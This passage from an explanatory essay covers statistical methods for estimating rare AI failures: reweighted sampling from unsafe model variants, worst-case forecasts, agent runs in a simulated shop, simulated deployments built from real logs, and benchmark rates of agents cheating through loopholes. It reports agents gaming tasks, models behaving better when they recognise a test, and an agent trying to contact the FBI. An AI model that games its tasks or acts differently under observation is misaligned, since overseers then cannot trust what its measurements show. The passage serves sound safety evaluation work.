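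Later studies tested larger models and full-length answers. Angell and colleagues sampled from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and reweighted the results, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures*, blended a model with a version that no longer tended to refuse. They measured how often several blends complied with a harmful request, then extrapolated to the original model. Their method separated requests that succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never do, using up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. Sorting requests is easier than estimating their exact probabilities, and the extrapolation can miss a failure that is common in the original model but not in the unsafe one.

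Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among new requests, but the evidence for these forecasts is less convincing. If F(τ) is the share of requests with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of *n* requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The forecasts matched the results well, but the "deployment" was only 2.3 times as large as the test. The 7,725 requests were also 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, split at random between the test and the deployment, so nearly every new request had a reworded version in the test. Rewording can change an elicitation probability by several powers of ten, so a good match was not guaranteed, but forecasting reworded requests is still much easier than forecasting requests on new subjects.

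### From one answer to a whole run

Almost all of this work concerns single answers, and very little covers whole runs by language-model agents. Angell and colleagues give a formula for importance sampling over several turns of conversation but leave testing it to future work. Its weights multiply at every turn, so it would have the same trouble with long runs as the altered supplier in the shop. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) shift their sampling towards partly written answers that look likely to end in the rare event. This resembles splitting, but within a single piece of text. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the chance of a safety violation per turn of conversation, averaged over a population of users.

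Schwarzer and Niekum did forecast whole episodes, although their agent was a small neural network that moves around a grid. Each task is a different layout, and its risk score is how far the agent's expected return falls short of the best possible. About 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. A test of 96 layouts usually included none of these, but a deployment of 1,920 included about three, so the forecast was too low. Training the agent to be predictable cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about as much as training it to get higher returns did.

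In a simulated shop, a world (a starting situation and a seed) corresponds to a request. Its elicitation probability is the share of runs in that world that end in disaster. The tester has to estimate this from repeated runs, because a bankruptcy isn't one fixed piece of text whose probability can be calculated directly. Running 100 worlds 100 times each would cost about $1 million at GPT-6 Sol's $104 per simulated year, and the tester still couldn't distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from zero in any one world.

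Another method needs less computation because it takes only one run per world. It records how close each run came to disaster, such as its lowest cash balance, and extrapolates from the closest calls. The extrapolation can be wrong if the agent behaves differently when it is in danger. If it stops all optional spending when cash falls to $1,000, balances below that may be much rarer than predicted. They may be much more common if it makes bigger bets instead. Like splitting, this method also can't be used to predict sudden failures.

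The agent's own mistakes can also create situations that a test of separate steps would miss. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous action at each of 6,000 steps, so 0.6% of runs fail. But in 1% of runs, it misreads a delivery date and spends its last 1,000 steps confused, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster at each. About 63% of those runs fail (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), which adds another 0.6 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A tester who measured only the ordinary steps would miss about half the risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempt to contact the FBI in Vending-Bench began with a similar mistake about deliveries.

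One way to include such situations is to start from real logs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the new model after release, and it was usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2, mostly because the test environment differed from the live one.

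They also tried this with 120,000 logs of coding agents, using another model to imitate the responses of files and tools. When that model had enough information about the original run, a model asked to pick out the real log was right only about half the time. But the older agent's choices produced the situations in those logs, and a new agent's choices may lead to different ones. The method also only counts failures, so, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a sample of one million conversations would probably miss a disaster that occurs once in 10 million.

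### Cheating in 25 scenarios

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models on 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures how often an agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these rates:

| Model | Rate of cheating |
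|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If every scenario counts equally, Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rates across the 25 scenarios add up to 0.628 × 25 = 15.7, so it must have cheated in at least 16 of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates add up to only 0.008 × 25 = 0.2, so it can't have cheated in more than a fifth of its runs in any one scenario. A difference this broad is good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash would also cheat more than GPT-6.2 Astra in similar situations.

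The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is much harder to interpret. Fable's overall cheating rate of about 4% could mean that it cheats in about 4% of runs in every scenario, like the even model, or that it cheats in every run of one of the 25 scenarios and hardly ever in the others. In the second case, replacing that one scenario could remove the gap, and an owner whose business resembled it would have an agent that always cheats. As with CEO-Bench's single world, more runs of the same 25 scenarios wouldn't show how the agent behaves in a new one. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations and a model never cheated in any of them, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of 11% on the share of situations in which it cheats.

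A model's measured cheating rate depends heavily on the situations tested. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios. It was still the most honest model in the CheatBench comparison, and Grok was again near the bottom, at 78%. The models' rough ranking was therefore more consistent across the two sets of tests than their cheating rates were.

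Rates can also be too low because the grader misses some of the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in agents' logs, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds for this reason. Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether logs came from tests or from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the logs from traditional tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

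A tester also could not use the method of Jones and colleagues to forecast the worst situation from Gray Swan's data. There are only 25 rates, so the ten highest make up two-fifths of the sample, and a line through them would mostly describe ordinary scenarios. With several hundred scenarios and a separate rate for each, the tester could at least check whether the highest rates fall on a line.
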